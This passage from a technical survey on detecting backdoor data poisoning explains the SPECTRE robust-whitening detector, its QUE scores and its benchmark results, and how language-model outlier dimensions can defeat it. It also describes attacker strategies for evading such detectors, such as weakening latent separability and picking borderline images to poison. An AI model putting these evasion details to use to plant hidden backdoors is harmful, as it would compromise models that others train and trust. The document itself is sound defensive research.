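Across all 252 settings, successful defence had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the clean share and 0.31 with recall. This makes sense when poison rates differ, because higher recall can still leave more poison in the data. Catching 70% of the poison at ε = 1% and r = 10% leaves 0.33% poison in the remaining data, whereas catching 90% at ε = 10% and r = 15% leaves 1.2%.

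When poison is rare, the absolute value of the clean share is a poor measure of how well a detector works. At 1% poison, the clean share is 99% before anything is removed. If the detector removes 10% of the data and catches no poison, the clean share is 98.9%, only about one percentage point below the 100% it would reach by catching all the poison.

The clean share's advantage over recall also comes partly from combining different poison rates, because a higher rate lowers the clean share and makes an attack harder to remove. For a fixed poison rate and removal share, the two measures rank settings identically by definition. At 1% poison, their correlations with successful defence were almost equal, at 0.87 and 0.86. But at 5%, Le and colleagues report 0.57 for the clean share and −0.05 for recall. Those settings differed only slightly in the share of data removed, so the definitions don't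 explain such a large gap.

The clean share doesn't predict which trigger will survive, either. At 5% poison and with 15% of the data removed, the best settings left a clean share of 99.83% for the fixed trigger and 99.67% for the adaptive one, but attack success after defence was 28% for the fixed trigger and zero for the adaptive one. Souly and colleagues found that attacks need a nearly constant number of poisons, which is a reason to count the remaining poisons as well. A user who plants poisons can calculate all these measures for many settings without further training, then retrain only for the few that leave the least poison.

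## Robust whitening with SPECTRE, step by step

Whitening with the clean covariance rescales every direction by the spread of the clean examples. This handles outlier directions that run across several coordinates, which standardising each coordinate misses, and the user doesn't need to know how many top directions to drop. But the user has to estimate the clean spread from a mixture of clean and poisoned activations, so SPECTRE uses an estimate that a small share of poison can hardly distort. Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE on small image classifiers.

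### Whitening with the true clean covariance

Suppose the user knew the clean covariance, Σ_clean. Multiplying each centred activation by the inverse square root of this matrix, Σ_clean^(−1/2), divides the activation's component along each principal direction by the standard deviation of the clean examples in that direction. The poison shift Δ becomes Σ_clean^(−1/2)Δ, so its length is measured in clean standard deviations.

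In the running example of 5,000 texts with 768 coordinates, whitening divides the outlier dimension by 20 and leaves the other coordinates unchanged. The poison direction keeps its variance of 1.71, which is now the largest because every other direction has a variance of about 1.

The detector still has to find that direction from a limited number of examples. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) gives a formula for data with variance 1 everywhere except for an additional β in one direction. With d coordinates, n examples and γ = d/n, the squared cosine between the measured top direction and the true one is

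cos² = (1 − γ/β²)/(1 + γ/β)

if γ is below β², and 0 otherwise. Here β is 0.71. The table also shows how many of the 100 poisons a detector would catch by scoring examples on the measured direction and removing 150.

| Coordinates | γ | Squared cosine | Poisons caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.97 | nearly all |
| 768 | 0.15 | 0.57 | about 97 |
| 4,096 | 0.82 | 0 | about 3, as by chance |

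The first row assumes that the user has reduced the activations to 50 directions and that the poison direction is among them. At 768 coordinates, the measured direction is far from the true one, but the poisons still lie 4.5 standard deviations from the clean examples along the measured direction. Without whitening, the detector caught only about 3 poisons.

Donoho and Ghorbani (2018), in *Optimal Covariance Estimation for Condition Number Loss in the Spiked Model*, study the same kind of covariance, with equal variance in all but a few directions, and assume normally distributed data. Real activations depart from both assumptions, so the values in the table are only a guide.

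Whitening can also make detection worse. If the trigger moves the outlier dimension itself by 60, the uncorrected detector catches about 70 poisons, as calculated earlier. Whitening reduces this shift to 3, which adds only 0.18 to the variance. With 768 coordinates, the measured top direction would contain no information about the poison. With 50 coordinates, the detector would catch about half the poisons. A user who whitens should therefore keep the uncorrected ranking for comparison.

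### Why ordinary whitening hides the poison

The covariance of all the examples is a poor substitute for the clean covariance because it includes the variance that the poison adds. Standardisation hides a shift along a single coordinate for the same reason, but ordinary whitening also hides a shift spread over many coordinates. Whitening gives every direction a variance of 1, so the top singular vector is arbitrary. In the example, the poisons are still 6 clean standard deviations from the clean mean, but the whitened covariance no longer shows in which direction.

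Ordinary whitening limits the size of the poison's shift, however large it was originally. If the shift is s clean standard deviations long, whitening reduces it to s/√(1 + ε(1 − ε)s²), which is always less than 1/√(ε(1 − ε)). At a poison fraction ε of 2%, the limit is about 7.1. A shift of 6 becomes 4.6, and a shift of 100 becomes 7.1.

In *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) construct a case in which both unwhitened scoring and ordinary whitening fail. The clean activations have variance σ² in every direction except one, u, where it is only δσ². All the poison lies at a single point, a distance a from the clean mean along u.

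Suppose σ² = 400, δ = 1/400 and a = 6, with 100 poisons among 5,000 examples and 768 coordinates. The clean variance along u is then 1. Without whitening, the combined variance is about 1.7 along u and 392 in every other direction, so the top singular vector is nearly perpendicular to u. The poisons' projections onto that vector lie almost exactly at the centre of the clean examples' projections, so the poisons get some of the lowest scores. Removing the 150 highest-scoring examples discards only clean ones, which raises the poison fraction from 2% to 2.06%. A larger σ² brings the top singular vector even closer to perpendicular to u, although δ must shrink in proportion to keep the poison 6 clean standard deviations away.

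Ordinary whitening gives all 768 directions the same variance, so the top direction is effectively random. Its squared cosine with u is very likely below 2/d, which puts the poisons within about a quarter of a standard deviation of the centre along that direction, and the detector again removes only clean examples. Whitening with the clean covariance instead makes u the direction of greatest variance.

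Real poisoned examples don't all lie at one point, and the argument covers only scores that use a single direction. The construction therefore shows that ordinary whitening can fail completely, but not how often it does.

### The steps of the algorithm

SPECTRE starts from a model trained on the suspect data and the activations of all examples with one label. It then works as follows:

1. Subtract the mean activation.
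2. Project the activations onto their top k singular vectors, which leaves k numbers per example.
3. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean examples with a robust estimator.
4. Subtract the estimated mean and multiply by the inverse square root of the estimated covariance.
5. Give each example a quantum entropy score, or QUE score.
6. Discard the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisons, and retrain the model.

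Hayase and colleagues write the removal budget as 1.5εn, where n is the number of clean examples with the target label. ε is the number of poisons divided by n, as in the work of Tran and colleagues.

Step 2 uses ordinary singular vectors of the contaminated data, so it can discard the poison direction before the robust estimation. Hayase and colleagues also considered choosing the directions with a robust form of principal component analysis, or splitting the data and projecting each half onto directions learned from the other, but neither improved the results.

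### Estimating the clean covariance

Step 3 uses a filter from *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017). The filter repeatedly searches for a quadratic statistic (a weighted sum of squares and products of coordinates) that varies more than it would in normally distributed data, then removes the examples with the most extreme values.

The simplest quadratic statistic is the square of one coordinate. If a coordinate is normally distributed around zero, its square divided by its variance has a variance of 2, whether the coordinate's variance is 1 or 400. A normally distributed outlier dimension therefore passes the test. Along the poison coordinate in the example, the value is about 5.9 because a few examples lie far from all the others. The filter responds to the shape of the distribution instead of its width, unlike a detector that uses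 only the largest variance.

The procedure first splits the examples into pairs, subtracts one member of each pair from the other and divides by √2. The differences have mean zero and the same covariance as the original examples, so the user doesn't need to know the clean mean yet. (The value of 5.9 is for these differences.) The filter then repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the covariance of the remaining differences.
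2. Remove any that are extremely far from zero relative to that covariance.
3. Find the quadratic statistic whose variance most exceeds the value expected for a normal distribution with the same covariance.
4. If the excess is small enough for the assumed poison fraction, stop and return the covariance.
5. Otherwise, remove the differences whose values of this statistic are too far from its median, and start again.

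A similar filter then estimates the clean mean from the whitened examples, using projections onto single directions instead of quadratic statistics.

The cut-off needs tuning. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a naive implementation often removed no outliers, so they adjust the cut-off until the filter removes between 0.5 and 1.5 times the assumed share of corrupted examples. In tests on artificial data with 10 to 100 dimensions and 5% corruption, the tuned filter's covariance estimate was almost as accurate as one computed from the uncorrupted examples alone.

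They also tested the filter on genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans, with artificial points added. The filter removed most of the added points but also some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data came from Turkey. A detector could make the same mistake with a rare but harmless kind of text. If the filter leaves such texts out of the covariance estimate, whitening makes them stand out like the poison.

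The filter also requires a lot of computation in high dimensions. A direct implementation stores a matrix with d⁴ entries for d dimensions, which is 100 million for 100 dimensions and about 280 trillion for 4,096. Hayase and colleagues avoid storing this matrix, which makes the filter several orders of magnitude faster, but the amount of computation still grows with the square of the number of dimensions.

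### QUE scores

After whitening, the user could score each example by the squared length of its activation or by its squared projection onto the top direction. Squared length includes every direction, so when the poison shifts only one, random variation in the others can hide it. The squared projection misses poison that lies in other directions. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, introduced a score between these two extremes. Hayase and colleagues use this version:

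τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I)/(‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

Here h is an example's whitened activation, Σ̃ is the covariance of all whitened examples, ‖Σ̃‖ is the variance along the top direction, and I is the identity matrix, the covariance that perfectly whitened clean data would have. Tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Q. The matrix exponential gives each principal direction a weight that depends on its variance λ:

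weight = exp(α(λ − 1)/(λ_max − 1))

A direction with variance 1 has weight 1, and the top direction has weight e^α. With α = 0, all directions count equally and the score is the squared length divided by k. As α approaches infinity, only the top direction counts. SPECTRE uses α = 4, which gives the top direction about 55 times the weight of a direction with variance 1. In the running example, reduced to 50 directions, the poison direction gets just over half the total weight.

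These weights balance favouring high-variance directions against spreading the weight evenly. Entropy measures the evenness, and its matrix version comes from quantum physics, hence the name. The original formula of Dong and colleagues uses exp(αΣ̃/‖Σ̃‖), without subtracting the identity, which in the example would give the poison direction only about 5 times the weight of the others. SPECTRE subtracts the identity, so its weights depend on how far a direction's variance exceeds the clean value of 1.

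In the example, squared length catches about 77 of the 100 poisons with 50 directions but only about 16 with 768, even when the clean covariance is known. With the same covariance, the squared projection catches nearly all of them with 50 directions and about 97 with 768. It does well because all the poison shifts in one direction and varies no more than the clean examples.

Hayase and colleagues tested several values of α on attacks that use coloured pixels as triggers. In the attacks with two or three pixels, each poisoned training image contains only one of those pixels, which spreads the poison over several directions. The table gives the number of poisoned images left after removal.

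| Attack | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 poisons | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| Two pixels, 250 poisons | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| Three pixels, 62 poisons | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the one-pixel attack, the poisoned images varied widely in many directions after whitening. The top direction was 36° away from the line joining the clean and poisoned means and didn't separate the two groups, but squared length did. In the three-pixel attack, the poisoned images varied strongly in only one direction, so squared length mixed a useful direction with many useless ones.

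Setting α = 4 left the fewest poisons, or tied for the fewest, in each of the three attacks. Dong and colleagues had already recommended this value as a rule of thumb, based on artificial data, word vectors and CIFAR-10 images with simulated dead pixels.

For the image and word experiments, Dong and colleagues whitened the data with the covariance of a separate clean dataset, such as about 5,000 other CIFAR-10 images. SPECTRE's robust estimator is for users who have no such dataset. A user with enough trusted examples can skip robust estimation and whiten with the covariance of those examples' activations in the suspect model.

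### Choosing k and finding the target label

If k is too small, the projection in step 2 may leave out the poison direction. If k is too large, the projection includes directions in which the clean activations are far from normally distributed, which makes the covariance estimate inaccurate. In one of Hayase and colleagues' image attacks, with 500 poisons, k had to be no more than about 55. In another, with 31 poisons, k had to be at least about 85.

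SPECTRE therefore tries every k up to a maximum. For each k, it removes the suspected examples and computes the ordinary covariance of those that remain. It then uses this covariance to whiten all the examples, including the removed ones, and averages their QUE scores. It selects the k with the highest average.

The average score equals the average variance over the k directions, weighted by Q. If the removal missed the poison, the covariance of the remaining samples still includes it, so whitening hides it and the average stays close to 1. If the removal caught all the poison, the poison direction in the running example has a variance of about 1.71. The average is then about 1.37 with 50 directions and 1.52 with 20, so the rule favours a small k as long as the k directions include the poison direction.

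On the image attacks, the rule worked nearly as well as choosing the best k in hindsight. With the rule, SPECTRE removed 98.2% of the poisons on average and 87.1% in the worst case. With the best k, it removed 98.6% and 90.3%. Fixed values of k were much less reliable. In the worst case, SPECTRE removed none of the poisons with k = 20 and only 4% with k = 100.

To identify the target label, SPECTRE repeats the search for every label and selects the one with the highest value of the same average score. It chose the correct label in every tested attack that succeeded more than 33% of the time. SPECTRE then removes examples from that class only, so with ten classes it discards a tenth as many as the original spectral detector, which removes examples from every class.

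However, the search always selects exactly one label, even in a clean dataset, so it would miss one if an attacker used two target labels. You can't tell from the score whether a class contains poison, because removing the most extreme examples lowers the variance of the rest and raises the average even in a clean class. Wang and colleagues adapt the search to federated learning and keep several suspect labels, 20% of the candidates in their experiments.

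### What the method requires

The user must supply an upper limit on the poison fraction, which sets when the filter stops and how many examples SPECTRE removes. If the limit is too low, SPECTRE may remove fewer examples than there are poisons. If it is too high, SPECTRE discards more clean examples, and the filter can stop while the data are further from normal. In three pixel attacks, Hayase and colleagues found that the share of poison caught changed little once they had removed as many examples as there were poisons. But they knew how many poisons there were, which a user would not.

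The number of examples is a more serious limitation. The filter's guarantee requires on the order of d²/ε² examples, because the filter has to check all d(d + 1)/2 quadratic statistics. For the 4,096-dimensional activations in the image experiments, there are about 8.4 million statistics, and d²/ε² is about 6.7 billion at ε = 5%. With only about 5,000 images per label, which make 2,500 pairs, many statistics would look abnormal by chance.

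Reducing the activations to 50 directions lowers the number of statistics to 1,275, but d²/ε² is still 1 million, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Diakonikolas and colleagues used far fewer examples in their tests on synthetic data, about 200 per dimension at 5% corruption. At that ratio, 5,000 examples would cover only 25 dimensions. SPECTRE's image experiments often used more than 25 dimensions, so their success does not follow from the guarantee or from those tests.

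The guarantee also assumes that the clean activations are normally distributed. The relative error of the estimated covariance is then on the order of ε·log(1/ε), regardless of the number of dimensions. After whitening, poison adds about ε|Δ|² to the variance along the poison direction, where |Δ| is now measured in standard deviations of the clean activations. That direction therefore stands out when |Δ|² is sufficiently larger than log(1/ε). The factor ε cancels because the added variance and the estimation error both shrink as poison becomes rarer.

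Wang and colleagues turn this into a detection guarantee that also applies outside federated learning. It requires a whitened shift of at least a constant times √(log(1/ε) + ξ), where ξ is an upper bound on the variance of the poisoned examples after whitening and must be below 1. With on the order of d²/ε³ examples, the remaining poison fraction is then at most a constant times ε^m. Any positive integer m works, but a larger m requires a larger shift.

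This requirement is much weaker than the original spectral detector's, in which the shift must grow in proportion to 1/√ε. If the poison fraction falls from 2% to 0.02%, the original detector needs a shift ten times as long, whereas √log(1/ε) rises by less than half. But SPECTRE needs far more examples to benefit from this, and the requirement that ξ be below 1 can fail in practice.

SPECTRE's guarantee does not apply to the one-pixel attack with 500 poisons, because the poisoned images varied far more than the clean ones after whitening. The proof also covers only the score with α = ∞. In this attack, that score missed 118 poisons, while the score with α = 4 missed none.

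## How much detection SPECTRE recovers on image classifiers

SPECTRE's guarantee requires far more examples than a single class usually has, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments. In Hayase and colleagues' main experiments, SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison, often in cases where the two older detectors removed almost none. It did worse on some other pairs of classes and in tests by other researchers.

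### The main experiments

Hayase and colleagues trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, reproducing the set-up of Tran and colleagues. The target label was "deer", with 5,000 clean training images. They tested three kinds of attack:

- Pixel attacks label pictures of trucks as deer and set one pixel to a fixed colour. In the versions with two or three pixels, each poisoned training image contains one of them, but the test images contain all of them, which strengthens the trigger.
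- Periodic attacks also use trucks, but add a regular wave pattern to the whole image. The version with two signals uses horizontal waves in some training images and vertical waves in others.
- Label-consistent attacks use real deer with their correct label. The attacker makes the animal hard to recognise, either with small adversarial changes or with an image generator called a GAN, and adds a small patch in each corner. The network then learns to rely on the patches.

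Each detector removed 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned. The clustering baseline had help from an oracle, a routine with access to the poison labels. The baseline ran 2-means many times, each time discarding one random image from the cluster the oracle identified as having the larger share of poison. A real user would have to guess the cluster. However, the baseline reduced the activations by principal component analysis, so it lacked the rescaling that Chen and colleagues' independent component analysis provides.

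The table gives the number of poisoned images that each detector removed.

| Attack and number of poisons | Top direction | Clustering with oracle | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| One pixel, 250 | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| One pixel, 125 | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| Three pixels, 250 | 0 | 35 | 241 |
| One periodic signal, 500 | 19 | 151 | 493 |
| Label-consistent (GAN), 250 | 47 | 78 | 250 |

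Removing the same number of images at random would have caught about 68 of 500 poisons, 18 of 250 or 5 of 125. With one periodic signal, the top direction did much worse than random removal, so the poisoned images must have been unusually close to the mean along it. Clustering usually caught two to three times as many poisons as random removal. In the one-pixel attack it caught 54, about as many as you would get by sampling at random from a cluster that contained all the poison and a third of the class.

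Hayase and colleagues then retrained the network for 15 attacks, the pixel and periodic ones with at least 125 poisons. After SPECTRE, no attack worked more than 0.4% of the time. After top-direction scoring, only the one-pixel attack with 500 poisons failed, and the others still worked between 14% and nearly 100% of the time. SPECTRE didn't have to find every poison. In the two-pixel attack with 250 poisons, it missed 13, but attack success still fell from 89% to 0.2%. Hayase and colleagues didn't retrain for the label-consistent attacks, so the only evidence for those is the number of poisons removed.

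SPECTRE also fails when there are too few poisons. With 31 poisons, it caught 30 in the one-pixel attack but none in the three-pixel attack. With 15, it caught none in any attack. Missing those 15 did no harm in these experiments, because 15 poisons never produced a backdoor that worked more than 2% of the time. But SPECTRE isn't guaranteed to detect every set of poisons large enough to create a working backdoor, so a model that learns a backdoor from fewer examples could be vulnerable to attacks that SPECTRE misses.

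### Why removing images sometimes strengthened the attack

In the one-pixel attack with 125 poisons, the backdoor worked 63% of the time without a defence and 83% of the time after top-direction removal. Hayase and colleagues point out that the roughly 187 images the detector removed were all clean images of deer, so removing them raised the share of poison among the images labelled deer.

But it increased only from 2.44% to 2.53%, which seems too little to explain a 20-percentage-point rise. Chance differences between training runs probably account for much of that rise, since Hayase and colleagues trained each poisoned model once and retrained once per defence. In the three-pixel attack with 125 poisons, the detector again removed only clean images, yet attack success fell from 62% to 35%.

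Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with several random seeds and the same poison rate. The success rate of WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. For three other attacks, which worked almost every time, it varied by less than half a percentage point. Removal counts are therefore better evidence than attack success when a backdoor works only part of the time.

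### What each step contributes

Hayase and colleagues also tested SPECTRE without some of its steps. One version scores several directions with QUE weights but doesn't whiten. Another whitens with the ordinary covariance of all the images, including the poisoned ones. The table also includes the original top-direction score for comparison, and its last row gives totals across the 18 attacks in this experiment. Some counts for full SPECTRE differ slightly from those in the main experiments.

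| Attack and number of poisons | Top direction | QUE, no whitening | QUE, ordinary whitening | QUE, robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 250 | 103 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| Three pixels, 125 | 0 | 0 | 37 | 123 |
| One periodic signal, 500 | 19 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| Two periodic signals, 500 | 176 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Two periodic signals, 125 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Label-consistent (adversarial), 125 | 1 | 1 | 125 | 125 |
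| Label-consistent (GAN), 250 | 47 | 246 | 239 | 250 |
| All 18 attacks, 5,250 | 43% | 54% | 78% | 99% |

Ordinary whitening supplies 52% of the gain over QUE scores without whitening, and robust estimation supplies the other 48%. When the gain is measured from the original detector instead, 19% comes from the change of score, 42% from ordinary whitening and 39% from robust estimation. The change of score makes a large difference in only a few attacks. In the GAN attack with 250 poisons, it raised the number detected from 47 to 246, so the poison must have lain in high-variance directions just below the top one.

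The share of SPECTRE's gain over unwhitened QUE scores that comes from ordinary whitening, rather than robustness, varies widely. It is 61% in the one-pixel attack with 250 poisons, 30% in the three-pixel attack with 125 poisons, and zero in the attack with two periodic signals and 125 poisons. For the label-consistent attacks taken together, it is 93%.

Ordinary whitening hides the direction of the poison shift, but it probably still helps because a poisoned image can remain far from the mean. The QUE score then works much like squared length, which can reveal the poison only if the shift is strong.

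This would explain why robustness matters more when there is less poison. In the pixel and periodic attacks, it accounts for 39% of the gain with 500 poisoned samples, 53% with 250 and 69% with 125. Hayase and colleagues describe the spectral signature as weaker in attacks with fewer poisoned samples, where length alone should fail.

Ordinary whitening has a different problem when poison is common, because it shrinks the shift. By the earlier formula, the shift cannot exceed 3.5 standard deviations with 500 poisons, compared with 6.5 with 125. With two periodic signals and 500 poisons, ordinary whitening missed 50 of the poisons that QUE scores had found without it. Whitening with the contaminated covariance can therefore worsen a reasonable ranking built from several directions.

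### Other pairs of classes

According to the SPECTRE paper's abstract, the method completely removes the backdoor. That is fair for the attacks that label trucks as deer, if it refers to attack success and not to every poisoned image. It doesn't always hold in an appendix that repeats the one-pixel and three-pixel attacks on nine other pairs of classes. The table gives the share of poison removed over all nine pairs.

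| Attack and number of poisons | Top direction | Clustering with oracle | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 | 76% | 54% | 99.6% |
| One pixel, 125 | 11% | 10% | 98% |
| Three pixels, 500 | 7% | 22% | 85% |
| Three pixels, 125 | 0.6% | 3% | 48% |

SPECTRE is still far better than the other two, but its 48% combines uneven results across the pairs. With three pixels and 125 poisons, it removed at least 108 poisons for four of the pairs, but only 47 and 27 for two others. It removed none when the attacker labelled deer as cars or frogs as birds, and only one when the attacker labelled dogs as cats. After retraining, the dog-to-cat attack worked 67% of the time, up from 53% before the defence.

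SPECTRE also failed even when there was more poison to detect. It removed 374 of the 500 poisoned images in the plane-to-truck attack, but the attack still worked 58% of the time. The remaining 126 were about as many as the smaller attack started with, and that attack worked 87% of the time without a defence. Six of the 36 attacks in the appendix still worked more than 10% of the time after SPECTRE, and all six used three-pixel triggers.

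Hayase and colleagues suspect that for some pairs the network merges clean and poisoned images early, so that their activations are hard to tell apart by the second-to-last residual block, the layer the detector uses. If so, whitening cannot help at that layer, and a user would have to try an earlier one. Hayase and colleagues did not test this explanation, but one could do so by fitting a line to known poisons at each layer, as described earlier. If they are right, the line would separate the rest of the poison at an earlier layer but not at the later one.

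For the two pairs where SPECTRE found nothing, it may also have searched the wrong class. Its search for the target label was reliable when the backdoor worked more than 33% of the time. These two attacks worked only 16% and 7% of the time with a single pixel, although they reached 54% and 21% with all three pixels. The appendix doesn't give the label SPECTRE chose.

### Tests by other researchers

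The most recent comparison, in *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), reports lower figures even though it gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images, which made the task easier. It tested detectors on ResNet-18, another residual network, with ten runs per attack. On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE found 86% of the poison on average over twelve attacks and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the clean images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it found 66% and wrongly flagged 0.3%. It found only 51% of the poison in an attack that blends a fixed pattern into each image.

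The poison fraction may explain part of the drop. Most of these attacks poisoned 1% or 5% of the whole dataset. CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per class, so relabeling 1% of the data makes half of the target class poison, and relabeling 5% makes it 83%. Robust estimation assumes that poison is a small minority, and in Tamang's experiment the unwhitened score fell to chance at 50%. Even on CIFAR-10, poison from a 5% attack makes up a third of the target class, while Hayase and colleagues never tested more than 9%.

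On both datasets, Yang and colleagues' own detector found more than 99.5% of the poison on average. It reconstructs each image's activation as a mixture of activations from trusted images of the same class, then looks for a shared direction in what remains. By default it uses 30 trusted images per class, whereas SPECTRE needs none.

Attackers can also reduce the separation on which all these detectors depend. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, put the trigger on some extra images but left their labels correct, so the network can't rely on the trigger alone and has to combine it with the image's content. The attack also uses weak or partial triggers in training and the full one at test time, which keeps its success rate high. SPECTRE removed almost all the poison in six standard attacks, but two attacks designed this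 way still worked more than 20% of the time after the defence.

Tajalli and colleagues confirm that the separation shrinks. With 0.3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the silhouette score for clean and poisoned images was 0.28 for an ordinary blended trigger and 0.15 for the version by Qi and colleagues. The two attacks worked 95% and 88% of the time, respectively. Tajalli and colleagues also ran ten defences, including SPECTRE, and found that none gave a reliable general measure of how well hidden an attack was.

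The choice of images to poison matters too. Hayase and colleagues don't select trucks that resemble deer. He, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, found that the more typical an image is of its own class, the further it tends to lie from the target class once poisoned. They therefore poison images to which a classifier assigns about equal probabilities for the two classes. In their theoretical argument, they measure a poisoned example's distance from the target class by its length after ordinary whitening, so whitening alone may not undo the advantage of choosing such images.

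SPECTRE's least favourable results come from the test least relevant to ordinary poisoning. Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images, for example ten per class. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) considers a dishonest provider who optimises a trigger while producing these images. The paper tests SPECTRE on equal numbers of clean and poisoned images from the target class, so guessing would be right half the time. Across 16 combinations of dataset, network and distillation method, SPECTRE's accuracy ranged from 20% to 100%, and it was 50% or lower in eight of them.

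Liu and colleagues tested SPECTRE against their attack on a set of images that was half poisoned and too small to estimate a covariance in more than a handful of directions. They conclude that SPECTRE is not a reliable defence against the attack. Their result is a reason not to use SPECTRE on tiny datasets, but it is little evidence of how well SPECTRE works on a class with thousands of images and a few per cent of poison.

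The unwhitened detector is not always a weak baseline. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) examines datasets that several attackers have poisoned at once. Of the existing defences it compares, top-direction scoring was the best on CIFAR-10 but failed on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. The version it tested removes 15% of each class, much more than Hayase and colleagues allowed when the poison was rare. The paper did not test SPECTRE.

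### How these networks differ from transformers with outlier dimensions

The image experiments show that robust whitening can recover a poison shift even when clean images vary much more in other directions. Hayase and colleagues attribute the failure of top-direction scoring to this difference in variance, and their plots support that explanation. In the two-pixel attack with 250 poisons, poisoned and clean images overlap along the two directions of greatest variance but separate along directions with less variance.

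However, they did not report any single coordinate with an extreme variance. The 4,096 activations in this network are the outputs of 64 filters at 64 positions in the image. Neighbouring positions tend to respond together, so a direction of high variance probably involves many coordinates. The variance was also spread over several directions in the similar network of Tran and colleagues, whereas one direction dominated the middle layers of the language models that Delisle and Tan measured.

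A single large coordinate does not necessarily make detection harder for SPECTRE, as long as its values are normally distributed. But if the coordinate is huge in only a few examples, the robust estimator may mistake those examples for poison. None of the experiments on image classifiers tests this case.

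## Robust whitening on language-model activations

In a language model, an activation coordinate that is huge in only a few harmless texts can cause SPECTRE to discard those texts and keep the poisoned ones.

### A harmless group that looks like poison

Suppose the outlier dimension in the running example responds to full stops. In 150 clean texts out of the 5,000, the pooled token is a full stop and the coordinate is 50. In the other 4,850 texts, including the 100 poisoned ones, it varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A value of 50 is modest compared with the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B.

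Whitening with the true clean covariance would work here. The full stops are part of the clean data and raise its variance along this coordinate to about 75, so whitening would divide the coordinate by nearly 9. The poison direction, with a variance of 1.71, would again vary most.

But SPECTRE has to estimate the clean covariance. Its filter checks a statistic that is 2 for normal data, 5.9 along the poison coordinate and about 16 along the full-stop coordinate. So the filter removes the full stops first and estimates a variance near 1 for the full-stop coordinate.

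Whitening then leaves the full-stop coordinate almost unchanged. The 150 full-stop texts add 0.03 × 0.97 × 50², or about 73, to its variance, while the poison adds only 0.71 to the variance of its own coordinate. The QUE score therefore gives the full-stop coordinate about 55 times the weight of an ordinary direction, and the poison direction only 1.04 times. The 150 full-stop texts get the highest scores and use up the removal budget, so all 100 poisons stay in the data.

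Much smaller groups can also determine the top direction. Five texts with the value 50 would add 2.5 to the variance, still more than the poison adds. If the group had 150 texts, a value of 5 in each would be enough.

SPECTRE's check makes this worse because it chooses the number of directions, k, and the target label that give the highest average QUE score after removal. With 50 directions, that average is about 1.37 when the detector has removed all the poison, but about 40 when it has removed the full-stop texts. In a dataset with several labels, SPECTRE could therefore select a clean class that contains a few unusual full stops and never examine the poisoned class.

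Even a better estimator cannot tell from the activations alone which group is harmless. The same 5,000 activations could have come from a dataset in which the 150 texts were the poison and the other 100 were a harmless group. Any method that uses only the activations would give both datasets the same scores, so it cannot be right about both.

Activation clustering has the same limitation. Tamang's size limit excludes only large clusters, so the detector would still flag a harmless group that makes up 3% of its class.

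### Where SPECTRE's assumptions fail

The robust estimator's normality assumption requires every quadratic statistic of the clean data to have almost the same variance as in normal data. A coordinate with two typical values violates this requirement, but the consequences depend on how rare the less common value is. The table gives the filter's statistic for a coordinate that takes exactly two values.

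| Share of texts with the rarer value | Filter's statistic (2 for normal data) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 21% | 2 |
| 10% | 4.6 |
| 3% | 16 |
| 1% | 50 |

The filter reacts only to values that are too high. If half of the texts end in a full stop and half in a question mark, it keeps both groups, and whitening correctly reduces the coordinate that separates them to variance one. Without whitening, the same coordinate would make the detector fail. SPECTRE is at risk only when the coordinate's rarer value occurs in fewer than about a fifth of the texts.

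Heavy tails, meaning more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, cause a similar problem. In the image classifiers, they occurred mainly in directions with less variance, so Hayase and colleagues could avoid them by keeping k small. Outlier dimensions in a transformer, however, are often among the directions with the most variance. SPECTRE's projection keeps the k highest-variance directions, so reducing k doesn't remove the outlier dimensions and may discard the poison direction instead.

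The shortage of examples is as severe as it was for images, and a better algorithm is unlikely to help much. Hayase and colleagues cite an estimator that needs only on the order of d examples, but its running time grows exponentially. They also cite a lower bound suggesting that no efficient algorithm can work with substantially fewer than d² examples. The user therefore still has to reduce the activations to a few dozen directions first, which risks losing a weak poison shift.

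### Telling a harmless group from a poisoned one

The easiest remedy is to end every input with the same ordinary word, as recommended earlier, so that no text has a full stop as its pooled token and the group does not form.

When the activations already exist, the user can subtract a separate mean for each pooled token. Texts pooled at a full stop then vary around 0 like all the others, and the poison shift becomes the top direction again. This works badly if the trigger is the pooled token, because the poisoned texts form their own group and subtracting its mean removes the poison shift.

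The user can also remove coordinates that already had extreme values in the original checkpoint. A trigger may still act through one of these coordinates, so a second ranking that keeps them is useful.

In the example, a user who read the 150 flagged texts would quickly see that they are harmless, because they all end in a full stop and share nothing else unusual. The user could then set them aside and run SPECTRE again on the remaining 4,850. The poison would now be the only group that stands out, and with 50 directions the second run should catch nearly all of it. Afterwards the harmless texts can go back into the training set. Real groups may be harder to interpret, particularly if the poison has correct labels and no visible trigger.

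### Whitening with trusted data

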